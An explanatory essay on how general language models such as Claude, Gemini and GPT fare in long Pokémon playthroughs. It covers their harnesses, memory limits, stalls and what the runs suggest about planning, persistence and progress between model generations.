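# What Long Game Playthroughs Show About Planning and Persistence in General AI Models

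## How a language model plays a long game, and what is in dispute

Since early 2025, a handful of developers have set general-purpose language models to play video games that take a person days to finish, and have streamed the attempts on Twitch. The models are the same ones the public uses to answer questions and write code: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. They differ from earlier game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which Google built specifically to play Go and which beat a human champion about a decade ago. The language models usually play Pokémon Red or the nearly identical Pokémon Blue, 1990s role-playing games for Nintendo's Game Boy. A single run can last hundreds of hours.

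Most tests ask a model a question and mark the answer. Graham Neubig, who works on language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Wall Street Journal that Pokémon lets an observer follow a model's reasoning and decisions toward one goal over a long stretch. He said this is closer to the work people now give these systems, in an article that Mint carried in January 2026. People disagree about how close it is.

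### Where the streams came from

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build software on Claude, began having Claude play Pokémon as a side project around June 2024. He said in an interview for Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted a way to watch how Claude copes with working for a very long time. He was partly inspired by Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which 1.16 million people jointly steered a game of Pokémon Red in 2014 by typing button names into a chat. In his early attempts, it was a big deal when Claude got out of the hero's house and found the professor who hands out the first Pokémon. He tried again with each major model, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he said, "you could squint and see signs of life". Anthropic's launch post for that model, *Claude’s extended thinking* (February 2025), included a chart of its progress through the game.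 The public stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, opened the same month.

Two independent developers followed. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no tie to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March 2025 and chose Blue, partly because Claude was already playing Red. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), he developed his software during the first run, changing it whenever Gemini had difficulty, and then began a second run with the final version. Jonathan Verron started GPT Plays Pokémon at the end of May, using OpenAI's o3 model. Kicevski (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 Model Tackles Pokémon Red Live on Twitch, Sharing Every Move*, presented that stream as OpenAI's own, but the Journal credits Verron and adds that the labs later gave the independent projects some support. Gemini and GPT had both finished an original Pokémon game by January 2026, and Claude finished one that May,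 according to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*.

### The course of Pokémon Red

The player controls a child who walks around a map of square tiles, catches wild creatures called Pokémon, and uses a team of up to six to fight other characters' teams in turn-based battles. Each Pokémon has a type, and the types beat one another roughly as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, a water attack does double damage to a fire Pokémon. Pokémon gain levels by winning. When the whole team faints, the player "blacks out", loses half their money and reappears at the last Pokémon Center, the building where teams heal. A defeat sets the player back but hardly ever ends the game, which matters when interpreting a long run.

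The player progresses by winning eight badges, one from each "gym leader". *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised program trained on the opening and sets out the order of events. The player starts in Pallet Town, picks a first Pokémon, runs an errand for the professor, crosses the maze of Viridian Forest and beats Brock in Pewter City for the first badge. A cave called Mt. Moon leads to Cerulean City, where Misty holds the second. The player must also help Bill, a man in a nearby house who has turned himself into a Pokémon, before the way to Vermilion City opens. These events make up about a fifth of the game, and their order becomes less fixed after Mt. Moon.

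The rest of the game is largely about getting past obstacles. Some require keys. The player must find one to use the lift in a dungeon called Rocket Hideout, a card key to get through the eleven floors of the Silph Co. office building, and another key, inside a ruined mansion, to enter the seventh gym. Other obstacles require a "hidden move", an ability that the player finds, teaches to a Pokémon and then uses on the map. Cut removes small trees, Flash lights dark caves, Surf crosses water and Strength pushes boulders. To get Surf and Strength, the player must visit the Safari Zone, a park that charges an entry fee and ejects visitors after 500 steps. With eight badges, the player can enter Victory Road, a cave of boulder puzzles that require Strength. The player then fights four strong trainers in a row, called the Elite Four, and finishes the game by beating the Champion.

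A person needs roughly 26 hours to finish the game. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a forum essay from the Claude stream's third attempt, takes that figure from HowLongToBeat, a site that lists completion times. One commenter doubted that it describes an average person, and the writer conceded that the site leans toward habitual players. Several commenters recalled that children get stuck too, sometimes in the first room.

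### One reasoning step

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text, so it needs software, called a harness, to show it the game and turn its replies into key presses. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang's description of his own set-up, gives a clear example. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy on an ordinary computer. The harness takes a screenshot, draws a grid over it, and reads the character's position, the state of the team and details of the map directly from the emulated machine's working memory. It sends all of this to the model, which reasons in writing and then answers or passes the problem to a specialised helper, such as a second copy of Gemini with instructions for finding routes. The harness reads the chosen button from the answer, presses it, waits for the game to respond, and takes the next screenshot.

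One such cycle is a reasoning step. Viewers of the Claude stream in early 2025 saw it as a paragraph of text followed by a button press. Engadget describes one case in which Claude remarked that it had met a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, on the way to a particular square, recalled its strategy of fleeing such fights to save strength, and acted on it. Between steps the model perceives nothing, so it has to infer from the next picture whether the character walked or bumped into a tree.

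Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this setup in *Continual Harness*. At each step *t*, the model receives a frame *o*ₜ (the screen image) and a text map *m*ₜ of the visible tiles, then selects an action *a*ₜ from a fixed set of buttons. They divide the harness into four parts: a system prompt (standing instructions given at every step), sub-agents (helpers for particular jobs such as battles), skills (routines the model can reuse) and memory. A minimal harness has a generic prompt and leaves the other three parts empty. In an expert harness, people fill them in by hand, and in an intermediate one, the model gets tools to fill them in itself.

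Some viewers have called the text map cheating. Its defenders point out that models read Game Boy graphics badly, and Karten and colleagues limit their map to what a person could read off the screen, with no list of objectives and no route-finding. During one stretch of the first Gemini run, Zhang removed the images, and the model played about as well without them. *Vision-only* has become a popular but loose label. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* examined nine open-source harnesses and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots.

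The range of actions a model can take has also grown. In Zhang's later runs, Gemini could write and run code, which it used to build its own route-finders and a routine for pressing long sequences of buttons. A single reasoning step may now move the character one tile or start a script that walks it across a map. Step counts from different streams are therefore not directly comparable, and Google's engineers give the same caution about their own charts.

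### Memory over tens of thousands of steps

Even the skilled human players that Pleines and colleagues recorded needed about 11,000 button presses on average to reach Cerulean City, with most of the game still ahead. Anthropic's early 2025 chart covers about 35,000 steps, in which its model earned three badges.

Every model has a context window, the most text and images it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, word fragments of about three-quarters of a word each. If each step uses 1,000 tokens for the picture, the game's status and a paragraph of reasoning, a modest estimate, then 35,000 steps use 35 million tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's window held 200,000 tokens, enough for 200 such steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's held a million, enough for 1,000.

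A bigger context window would help less than its size suggests. The model has to process its whole context again at every step, so a long history increases the computation needed for each button press. It may also make the play worse. Google's engineers observed that once Gemini's context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans, though they call this observation anecdotal.

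So the harness discards most of the record through compaction, which replaces all or much of a full context window with a summary so that the run can continue. Zhang's harness did this in two layers. Every 100 turns it replaced the detailed record with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the existing summaries again. To remain in the summaries at turn 10,000, a clue from turn 50 had to be kept through eleven rewritings, one at turn 100 and one at each thousand. If any of them left the clue out, the model lost it unless it came across the clue again in the game or the harness had stored it elsewhere.

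A model's main lasting memory within a run is its notes, which are files that it writes and rereads, since playing does not alter the model itself. Hershey gave Claude such files early on, and for a time a second copy of Claude checked them for errors. According to Summify's automatic digest of a podcast interview with Hershey, the notes took up to 8,000 of the roughly 100,000 tokens that Claude received at each turn, and recent messages and screenshots made up most of the rest. If that is about right, Claude's notes from weeks of play would fit on about a dozen pages. Gemini had no notepad in its first runs. Zhang's harness instead gave it a ranked list of goals that it could change and a map that automatically recorded each tile it had seen and how often it had stood there. Zhang added a notepad in later runs.

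Notes can also cause problems, because a model rereading them doesn't remember how good the evidence was when it wrote them. *On getting unstuck* found that Claude would write down a wild guess and later treat it as settled. Google's engineers describe a similar problem in Gemini, which they call "context poisoning". A false belief about the game gets into both the goals and the summaries, and can take a very long time to remove. Deleting notes can do harm too. After a blackout returned Claude to a Pokémon Center outside Mt. Moon, it concluded that it had already crossed the cave and erased its notes on the route through it.

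Errors like these can lead to a stall, a long stretch in which the model keeps giving reasons and pressing buttons but makes no progress in the game. In one early run, Claude stalled inside Mt. Moon for 78 hours.

### Planning and persistence

Nearly every argument about these runs involves persistence and planning, which people often confuse. Persistence is pursuing a goal over a long time despite failures. Planning is choosing present actions to meet later needs, including steps that depend on one another.

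A small tree in Vermilion City shows the difference between planning and persistence. It blocks the way to the third gym, and only the move Cut removes it. To get past, a player must fetch Cut from a ship in the harbour, catch a Pokémon that can learn it, put that Pokémon on the team, and teach it the move. A persistent player that doesn't plan would search the town until it found Cut on the ship, return to the tree, discover that nothing on its team could learn the move, and leave again to catch something that could. It would get through eventually. A player that plans would work out the four requirements beforehand, catch a suitable Pokémon on the way to the ship, and clear the tree on its first return. But if it lacked persistence, it might still give up after losing one fight on board.

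Actual runs mix planning and persistence. In Zhang's first run, Gemini did get the move Cut, and it caught a Bellsprout, which it named Choppy, to use it. In another run, it lost to Misty, who uses water-type Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against water, by about 25 levels in total before it beat her. Choosing those two was planning on a small scale, and training them for that long was persistence.

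### Three readings of the same runs

Some observers take the stalls as a warning that a model which loses track of its goal in a children's game, and cannot detect the lapse, will do the same in a real job that lasts weeks.

Others use milestones, fixed points in the story such as a badge or a cleared dungeon, to measure progress from one generation of models to the next. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* takes this view of the Claude stream in particular, arguing that its harness helps the model less than the other harnesses do.

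A third group thinks we can learn little about either question from games, because a game built for children differs too much from real work and because developers can too easily fit a harness or a model to one famous title. On this view, a model may stall because it interprets 1990s graphics poorly, or finish because it was given a good map.

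## The view that stalls in games foreshadow failures on long tasks

People who see the stalls as a warning point out that a long game and a long piece of work make similar demands on an agent, meaning a model that acts repeatedly toward a goal with little supervision. In both, the agent must pursue an aim for days, remember what it has already tried, and drop ideas that turn out to be wrong. Hershey built the Claude stream around this resemblance, and he told Engadget that many of Anthropic's customers care about how effective Claude is as an agent. In the article that Mint carried, he added that he often shares with customers what the game has taught him about building software around a model, which suggests he thinks the problems also occur outside the game.

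Hershey did not conclude from the stalls that Claude would fail at work, though. He told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still make a guess and spend hours "believing that's true and making dumb decisions in the meanwhile". He saw this as progress, because earlier models would do so more or less forever. Neubig, who likened the game to the work people now give AI, made no forecast. Mainly, people who watched the streams drew the pessimistic conclusion.

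*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* sets out this view. Quoting a friend who had watched much of the stream, the writer said that Claude reasoned well over short stretches, such as a battle, but lacked "executive function", meaning the ability to set goals, rank them and attend to the right things. By then Claude had a better note system and navigated more easily. The friend thought this only made the remaining weakness clearer, because good notes can't help a model that wrongly decides it has finished and throws them away. The writer concluded that AI was still far from dependable agents, and that the shortest forecasts of human-level AI would need some new paradigm to come true.

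On this view, finishing a long game takes certain general abilities, and models stall because they are short of them, so they will also stall on other long tasks that require those abilities. The argument depends mostly on the claim about why the models stall. If Claude got lost because of something peculiar to Game Boy games, the conclusion about other long tasks doesn't follow.

The argument is somewhat stronger because the game is forgiving. It was designed for children, a player who loses a battle only loses money and has to walk back, and nothing gets worse while the player wanders in circles. A model that wastes a week there could presumably do more damage in a job with deadlines and irreversible mistakes.

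However, Claude couldn't ask anyone for help or search the internet during the stream, as most workers can. A commenter on the essay argued that people hit equally silly obstacles all the time and get past them in those two ways, and that without them he would have to abandon the core of his own work. The writer's defenders answered that a missing search engine can hardly explain 50 hours in one small cave. Both points seem right. The friend guessed that Claude would have got ten times as far with some human guidance about once an hour. If that is anywhere near true, the stalls are a warning about unsupervised work much more than about supervised work.

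### Where Claude stalled

Step counts for these runs are approximate because they come from write-ups by regular viewers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first public run ended after its notes filled with false statements about its progress and what to do next, which kept it searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. On the second run, it took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels and a few opponents. At very roughly 250 steps an hour, that would be nearly 20,000 steps. Claude then earned a second badge but got permanently stuck because it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. It walked the same circuit of buildings, sometimes complaining that the game might be broken, until the run ended at 35,000 steps. On the third run, it soon got lost in Mt. Moon again.

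Anthropic released four more models over the next several months: Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They reached the same places faster than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but none got further into the story. Two obstacles in the middle of the game stopped them: Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym, led by Erika.

Claude Opus 4.5, playing around the turn of 2026, was the first to get past both. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, and some viewers wondered whether Anthropic had fixed the main problems. It then got stuck at Erika's gym, which stands behind another of the small trees that Cut removes. Claude correctly thought that Cut was involved, but it spent about 8,000 steps, or four days, walking around the top of the building, trying to pass through walls and cut through the roof. It eventually left for Rocket Hideout, where it lost another 9,000 steps in a maze of arrow tiles that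 slide the character along. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree almost at once.

The Silph Co. office building took just over 50,000 steps, compared with about 29,000 for everything before it. Claude needed a card key that was lying in an out-of-the-way room. It searched the building's floors repeatedly for weeks but rarely noticed the key. When it did, it mistook the key for an unimportant bystander, even though the harness put a small text label on it. It eventually picked up the key on a trip no different from the others.

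Claude took about 112,000 steps to complete the ruined mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. It could not match the switches it had pressed to the barriers that were open, and kept recording wrong conclusions about them. When it found the key to the seventh gym, viewers credited luck. They had expected the Safari Zone, which limits each visit to 500 paces, to be harder, but Claude finished it in about 8,000 steps by searching methodically and keeping good notes.

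It then reached Victory Road and was stuck on the boulder puzzles at about 230,000 steps. The stalls at the gym, in the arrow maze, in Silph Co. and in the mansion account for about 179,000 of those steps, more than three-quarters. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, and Hershey's stream restarted from the beginning. Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but stayed there for months.

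### How a stall forms and why it lasts

Many of these stalls began with a false belief about the game that the model kept writing down and acting on. Claude's 78 hours in Mt. Moon are a good example because viewers could follow how the belief sustained itself. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but the game uses that name for the road on both sides of the mountain. Claude was on the near side, and concluded that the road there must lead to the city and that the cave was a wrong turn. Whenever it wandered into the cave and started to make progress, it deliberately let its team faint to return to the Pokémon Center outside. This undid the progress that would have shown the belief to be wrong, and Claude went back to looking for a road that did not exist.

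The notes make this harder to escape because guesses and facts look the same in them. One viewer noticed that Claude also tended to return to the places its notes mentioned most often. When it reached a ladder in Mt. Moon that it had seldom seen, it turned around and ran back to check one it had already visited hundreds of times. This is the wrong way to explore, since the places mentioned most are usually ones the model has already searched.

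*On getting unstuck* describes the same pattern of a model coming to treat a guess as fact, but part of the essay is Opus 4.7's answer to a question about its favourite moments of being stuck. A model has no memory of earlier models' runs, so its answer presumably drew on what people had written about them. The viewers' reports from the time are better evidence.

Gemini had the same trouble with a different harness. *Gemini 2.5* describes its search in Pokémon Blue for an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in that game. In later remakes, the player gives tea to a thirsty guard who blocks a road, but in Blue the player buys a drink from a vending machine instead. Gemini had evidently picked up the later version from its training data, and it spent many hours trying to find the tea. This was a case of context poisoning. Such a falsehood probably lasts because it is in both the goals and the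 summaries, so if the model corrects one copy, the next summary can restore it from the other. The paper adds that context poisoning can lead to the "black-out" strategy of letting the whole team faint to get out of a place, which Claude also used. Engadget described one of Claude's deliberate blackouts, in the third run, as a novel solution, but it returned Claude to the side of Mt. Moon where it had entered.

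Both harnesses included a safeguard against this. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), a paper on describing exactly what such systems feed to a model, reproduces Google's account of the one for Gemini. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context as the player, criticised its performance and tried to point out hallucinations, which are falsehoods that a model produces as if they were facts. Because the critic read the same context, a false goal reached it too, and Google's engineers list the critic among the causes of Gemini's fixations. Claude's critic did better in Mt. Moon, where it recognised that Claude was going in circles, and Claude then went through the cave. A critic can probably catch a loop more easily than a falsehood, because a loop shows in the recent moves, while checking a falsehood requires a source outside the context.

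#### Seeing what the goal suggests

Opus 4.5 made odd mistakes when it was close to what it was looking for. In Rocket Hideout it was searching for a lift to its right, but the only way there began with two arrow tiles on its left. The model visited the spot dozens of times and, by one viewer's count, noticed those tiles on fewer than five visits, though elsewhere it seemed to have no trouble telling arrows from other tiles. It also reported seeing the lift in a plain grey wall.

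Erika's tree shows the effect even more clearly. While Claude was looking for an open path, it walked past the tree without mentioning it. Minutes later, after it had given up on finding a path, it noticed the tree on the way back. The image was much the same both times, and only the goal in Claude's context had changed.

The viewer who collected these cases suspected that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each input matters for the next output, was filtering out whatever seemed irrelevant to the current goal. People do something similar. In a well-known experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Nobody has tested this explanation by examining Claude's internals during the game, so it remains a guess. The two examples do show the pattern, though, and it makes a false belief last longer. A model that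 expects the key to be somewhere else will misread the key's label as a bystander, then note one more floor as having no key.

#### Failing to notice repetition

To break out of a loop, a model must have a record of having been there before, connect that record to what it is doing now, and treat the match as a reason to do something else. The Claude runs went wrong at each of these steps.

The model often has no full record of its earlier steps. If a lap of Silph Co. takes more steps than fit in the context window, the model has only summaries and notes of the previous lap, and these may omit the detail that matters. Opus 4.5 was much better than earlier models at noticing that events were repeating, but only within its context window. Its worst stalls were in large buildings.

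Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did not act on the records it kept. It wrote in its notes that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through the eastern barrier in Mt. Moon, then tried the barrier again the next time it came up on screen. Google's engineers found that Gemini tended to repeat past actions once its context had grown long, which suggests that keeping more history can make the problem worse. A language model continues the text in front of it, so a long record of walking into a wall gives it a pattern to continue as well as evidence about the wall.

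Several viewers thought Claude lacked the boredom that people feel. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* suggested a more specific difference. Walking around and choosing menu items soon become automatic for a person, so the one point where they keep failing stands out. Claude takes about as long over an ordinary step as over the step where it always fails, so nothing distinguishes the failure.

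Making a model quicker to give up doesn't fully solve the problem of stalling. Viewers thought that Opus 4.7 changed tactics more readily when it was stuck, which helped it within a puzzle. But it also left whole dungeons it could have finished and wasted time travelling between them. In one dark cave where it was struggling, it left to fetch the move that lights up caves, although its harness already marked the tiles it could walk on and staying would have been quicker. To know when to stop, a model has to estimate whether its next attempt is likely to work, which is harder than counting attempts.

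#### Deleting notes and neglecting later needs

A harness limits how much a model can reread at each step, so the model has to decide which notes to delete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet deleted its route through Mt. Moon because it thought it had finished with the cave. In Victory Road, Opus 4.6 wrote down what a floor switch looks like, and according to one viewer the note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its files. To prune well, a model has to predict which facts it will need, and it probably won't see a description of a floor tile as useful until the next boulder puzzle.

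Claude showed the same weakness in how it handled its goals. The friend quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could either train its team or advance through the game, depending on its current goal, but could hardly do both at once. When its team was moderately hurt, it abandoned training entirely. When the team was clearly too weak to get through, it did not switch to gaining a few levels and turning back.

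Opus 4.5 still worked this way. In the Safari Zone it collected the move Surf but left behind a set of gold teeth, even though it had mentioned them earlier. The player returns the teeth to the park's warden in exchange for the move Strength, which is needed to finish Victory Road. The oversight did little harm, because after the mansion Claude realised what it was missing and used its notes to get back quickly. That counts somewhat against the pessimistic view, since viewers thought earlier models might never have recovered. But the recovery also depended on the gold teeth still being in the park more than 100,000 steps later, and in a real job a missed opportunity often won't stay open that long.

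Google's engineers report that long runs also went wrong when the health of Gemini's team ran low. Its written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or leave the dungeon immediately, its play visibly worsened, and for stretches it stopped using its route-finding helper. The engineers call this "panic" because the output resembled panic, and they don't claim that the model felt anything. They observed the drop in quality but did not measure it, though Twitch viewers also learned to recognise the episodes. Gemini usually then tried to escape, for instance with Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Earlier Claude models also used Dig when they were in trouble in caves, and on Victory Road this would have reset every boulder they had moved. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig early in its run, which some viewers counted as luck.

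### A worker who cannot form new memories

The viewer who described most of Opus 4.5's run compared it to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new memories and relies on constant note-taking. Opus 4.5 similarly knew a great deal about Pokémon from its training, and it could keep track of roughly the last quarter of an hour well enough that it often seemed to remember. It lost anything older unless it had written it down. It could follow a correctly recorded route again about as well as a person could, but it could lose days when a note was wrong.

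The comparison understates one of the model's limitations. People with this kind of amnesia can usually still learn a physical skill by practising, even though they don't remember the practice. A language model does not change at all while it plays, so after 200,000 steps Opus 4.5 was no better at walking through a door than at the start, unless something in its notes helped.

One commenter applied this comparison to work. People who cannot form new memories struggle to hold most jobs, however intelligent they are, and he thought the same limit was a main reason language models were more impressive than useful. The viewer who made the comparison expected later versions of Claude to share the limit until someone found a better way to give models lasting memory. That may be too strong as a forecast of performance, since Opus 4.7 finished the game with the same basic arrangement of a context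 window and notes, plus a store of saved screenshots. Poor memory made Claude slow and easy to derail, and better reasoning and note-keeping reduced these problems without removing their cause.

This part of the pessimistic case should carry over most readily to other work, because it doesn't depend on the game. Any agent whose task outgrows its context window must rely on summaries and notes. Viewers of the early stream had already noticed similar loops in a test where models ran a simulated vending-machine business.

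### Were the stalls failures of eyesight?

Many people who build or study these systems would attribute the stalls mainly to Claude's poor vision. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that a language model's first difficulty is understanding what the pixels mean. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes Hershey telling Ars Technica that Claude was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all". Claude did well with the game's text, including battles, but badly with its tiny pictures. Engadget lists poor vision among the primary reasons for Claude's struggles. If poor vision is the main reason, the stalls predict little about an agent that reads contracts or writes code, since nearly everything such an agent needs comes as text.

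Good evidence supports the objection. In early 2025, models confused doors, trees and people, and sometimes chose the wrong first Pokémon because they could not tell apart three balls on a table. Opus 4.5 saw much better and had little difficulty with Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon, where its predecessors had lost days. But note-keeping and the ability to escape loops improved at the same time, so the timing does not show which improvement was responsible for the progress.

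Victory Road is a closer test. Its puzzles require the player to push a boulder onto a switch, which appears on screen as a floor tile with a round mark. According to one account of the runs, neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could see the switch. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but this became hopeless in later puzzles, which had more tiles. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic advertised as having better vision, saw the switches and got through. On this account, poor vision caused Opus 4.6's months-long stall.

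Another regular viewer disputes this. By his account, Opus 4.6 could see the tile but mostly failed to reason from what it saw. It described the tile as looking different from those around it and sometimes suggested that it might be a switch. More often it took the tile for an item and lost interest, because it generally ignored items. At other times it established that the tile wasn't an item and dismissed it as decoration. It also occasionally stated the obvious plan, to find the target tile before moving the boulder, but then got distracted by a ladder or went back to bumping into walls. A player who needs somewhere to push a boulder and sees one walkable tile unlike all the others should try that tile first.

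The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because a faint or unstable impression of the tile would lead the model to describe it on some visits and miss it on others. If so, better vision would help by making the clue harder to dismiss. Memory plays a part too. A child who has reached Victory Road remembers what items look like and can rule them out at a glance, while Opus 4.6 had to identify the tile afresh each time. A year earlier, a commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* had argued for separating Claude's weaknesses into memory, vision and executive function. He guessed that its executive function might be roughly human and that its visual memory was worse than a six-year-old's.

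The run by Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the matter, because its harness had changed as well. The model could now zoom in on part of the screen, though it turned out not to need this for the switches, and it could save screenshots and press more buttons in one step. Seeing the switches clearly didn't make the puzzles easy either. In one puzzle, Claude's notes and saved screenshots both placed the switch to the left, but the model still took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

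How much the objection explains depends on the stall.

| Stall | Length | Part that eyesight played, going by viewers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 hours | Some. Claude inched along solid walls looking for exits, but the belief about Route 4 was a mistake about a name |
| Bill, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Until the run ended | Little. Claude kept repeating the same visits and tried nothing new |
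| Erika's gym, Opus 4.5 | About 8,000 steps | Partial. Claude missed the tree while looking for a path, and saw it once it had stopped |
| Arrow maze, Opus 4.5 | About 9,000 steps | Partial. Claude could recognise arrows elsewhere |
| Silph Co., Opus 4.5 | Just over 50,000 steps | Partial. Claude often missed the key, and also dismissed it when it noticed it |
| Cinnabar mansion, Opus 4.5 | About 112,000 steps | Unclear. Claude may have misread some barriers, but its main trouble was keeping track of switches |
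| Victory Road, Opus 4.6 | Months | Large, though viewers disagree about whether Claude saw the switch |

The Victory Road stall best supports the objection, and it is weak evidence that models are generally unable to do long work. The mansion stall, the longest with a step count, took up nearly half of Opus 4.5's run, and viewers blamed it chiefly on poor record-keeping. Gemini's hunt for the tea had nothing to do with sight. Its harness supplied much of the game's state as text, yet Gemini still spent hours looking for an item that the game doesn't contain.

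Visual mistakes can also cause other failures, so the two can't be cleanly separated. If Claude misreads a barrier as open and writes that down, the first mistake is visual, but the week of wrong turns that follows comes from trusting the note. An agent that works only with text would make fewer visual mistakes, but it would still sometimes misread a file or misunderstand an instruction, and it would have to catch those mistakes in notes that mix guesses with facts. A card game such as Slay the Spire, which people have also given to language models, has no tile world to navigate, so it shows the other weaknesses more clearly.

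## The view that game milestones track progress between model generations

Hershey has restarted Pokémon Red with each major Claude release, and comparing the runs gives a more hopeful picture than any single stall. Opus 4.5 had little trouble in Mt. Moon, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had spent days lost. People who use the game to measure progress care mostly about such comparisons. They accept that every model so far has played worse than a child in some respects, and look at how much the next one improves.

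Hershey held this view from the beginning. In the week Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet, he told The Information that the game was "a much more visceral way of seeing general improvement on intelligence". Dianne Na Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, said in the same article that benchmark scores no longer fully measure a model's abilities, much as an SAT score doesn't measure how smart a person is. Multiple-choice questions can't measure how well a model pursues a goal on its own.

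The laboratories then began to cite the game when they launched models. Anthropic charted 3.7 Sonnet's badges, and Google devoted several pages of its technical report to Gemini's run through Pokémon Blue. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it showed a navigation guide the model had written for itself while playing. Companies choose what to show at a launch. The guide was an advance in note-keeping, but Opus 4 got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet had.

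### Why a children's game appeals as a gauge

Pokémon Red has hardly changed since 1996, so a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 have to cross the same cave. Researchers keep replacing written tests as models master them, which makes it hard to compare scores over several years. The game can also measure a wide range of ability. The weakest model Hershey tried could not get started, and no Claude model finished the game for more than two years, so there was always room to improve.

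People outside the field can also understand game results without help. A forum commenter pointed out that a benchmark score means little to someone who hasn't studied the questions, and that anyone who has studied them has probably seen the model's answers too. That person can easily end up judging how hard the questions are by how well the model did. Many people, however, formed their opinion of Mt. Moon when they played Pokémon as children, long before any language model attempted it.

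The streams are also public, so a laboratory can't quietly drop a bad result such as Claude's months of failure at the same gym, which thousands of people watched.

The milestones are a crude scale, though, because they rank models but the distances between milestones vary enormously. Opus 4.5 spent longer in the Silph Co. building than on everything before it. The order of the milestones isn't strict either, because the player can do many of the middle events in different orders. A chart of the Claude runs showed smooth upward progress, but one viewer noticed that in the raw step data, Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do something else, and came back later.

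### The record so far

The table gives the furthest point each model reached. The step counts for Claude are again mostly viewers' estimates.

| Model | When it played | Game | Furthest point | Steps or hours | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | Red | Could not get the game going | | Hershey's early private version |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Red | A little further | | Hershey's early private version |
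| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | From February 2025 | Red | Third badge | About 35,000 steps in Anthropic's chart | Simple tools and notes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | May to late 2025 | Red | No further than 3.7 Sonnet | Fewer steps than 3.7 Sonnet to the same places | Much the same, with small changes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Finished May 2025 | Blue | Finished | 106,505 steps, 813 hours | Helpers for routes and boulder puzzles, which Zhang changed during the run |
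| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Mid-2025 | Blue | Finished | About 406 hours | Final version of the same software |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Red | Finished | About 6,500 steps | Verron's, with a map and longer button sequences |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Crystal | Finished | | Zhang's later version |
| GPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | Crystal | Finished | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Fairly minimal, with a map that fills in as the model explores |
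| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 to February 2026 | Red | Victory Road | About 230,000 steps when the run ended | Simple, with an easier arrow maze |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | From February 2026 | Red | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there, then months stuck | Simple |
| A Gemini model | About March 2026 | Blue | Finished | | Weaker than before: no map and no ready-made helpers |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished May 2026 | Red | Finished | Steps not comparable with earlier runs | Zoom, saved screenshots, more buttons per step |

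Pokémon Crystal is a later game in the series, longer and more complex than Red or Blue. GPT-5.1 took about three times as long on it as a person would.

The table can't be used to rank the three companies because the runs used different harnesses. GPT-5.1 used less than a tenth as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run and played a longer game, but Verron's harness let it do much more in each step and gave it better tools. Nobody has run all the leading models to the end in one harness, because full runs are slow and expensive and each of the three main harness developers gets free use of only one company's models.

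Comparisons within one stream are more informative. GPT-5 finished Red in about a third of the roughly 18,000 steps o3 needed on Verron's stream. Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about a seventh of the steps Opus 4.5 took. A person could notice either change without knowing much about AI.

Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5, but much of the sevenfold gap in steps to Victory Road comes from two buildings where Opus 4.5 did exceptionally badly. Silph Co. and the Cinnabar mansion took it about 162,000 steps. Viewers thought it was unusual among the Claude models in treating items on the ground as worthless, which helps explain why it passed over the card key for so long. Without those two buildings, it would have reached Victory Road in roughly 40,000 to 70,000 steps, while Opus 4.6 took 30,000 with both included.

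Completion times can change a lot without a new model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's second run took half as many hours as its first, and the main difference was that Zhang had finished adjusting the software.

### The flat stretch of 2025

Claude kept improving between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, although game milestones alone would suggest it had stopped. The four models in between reached the same obstacles in fewer steps, and they also got better at other work, especially programming.

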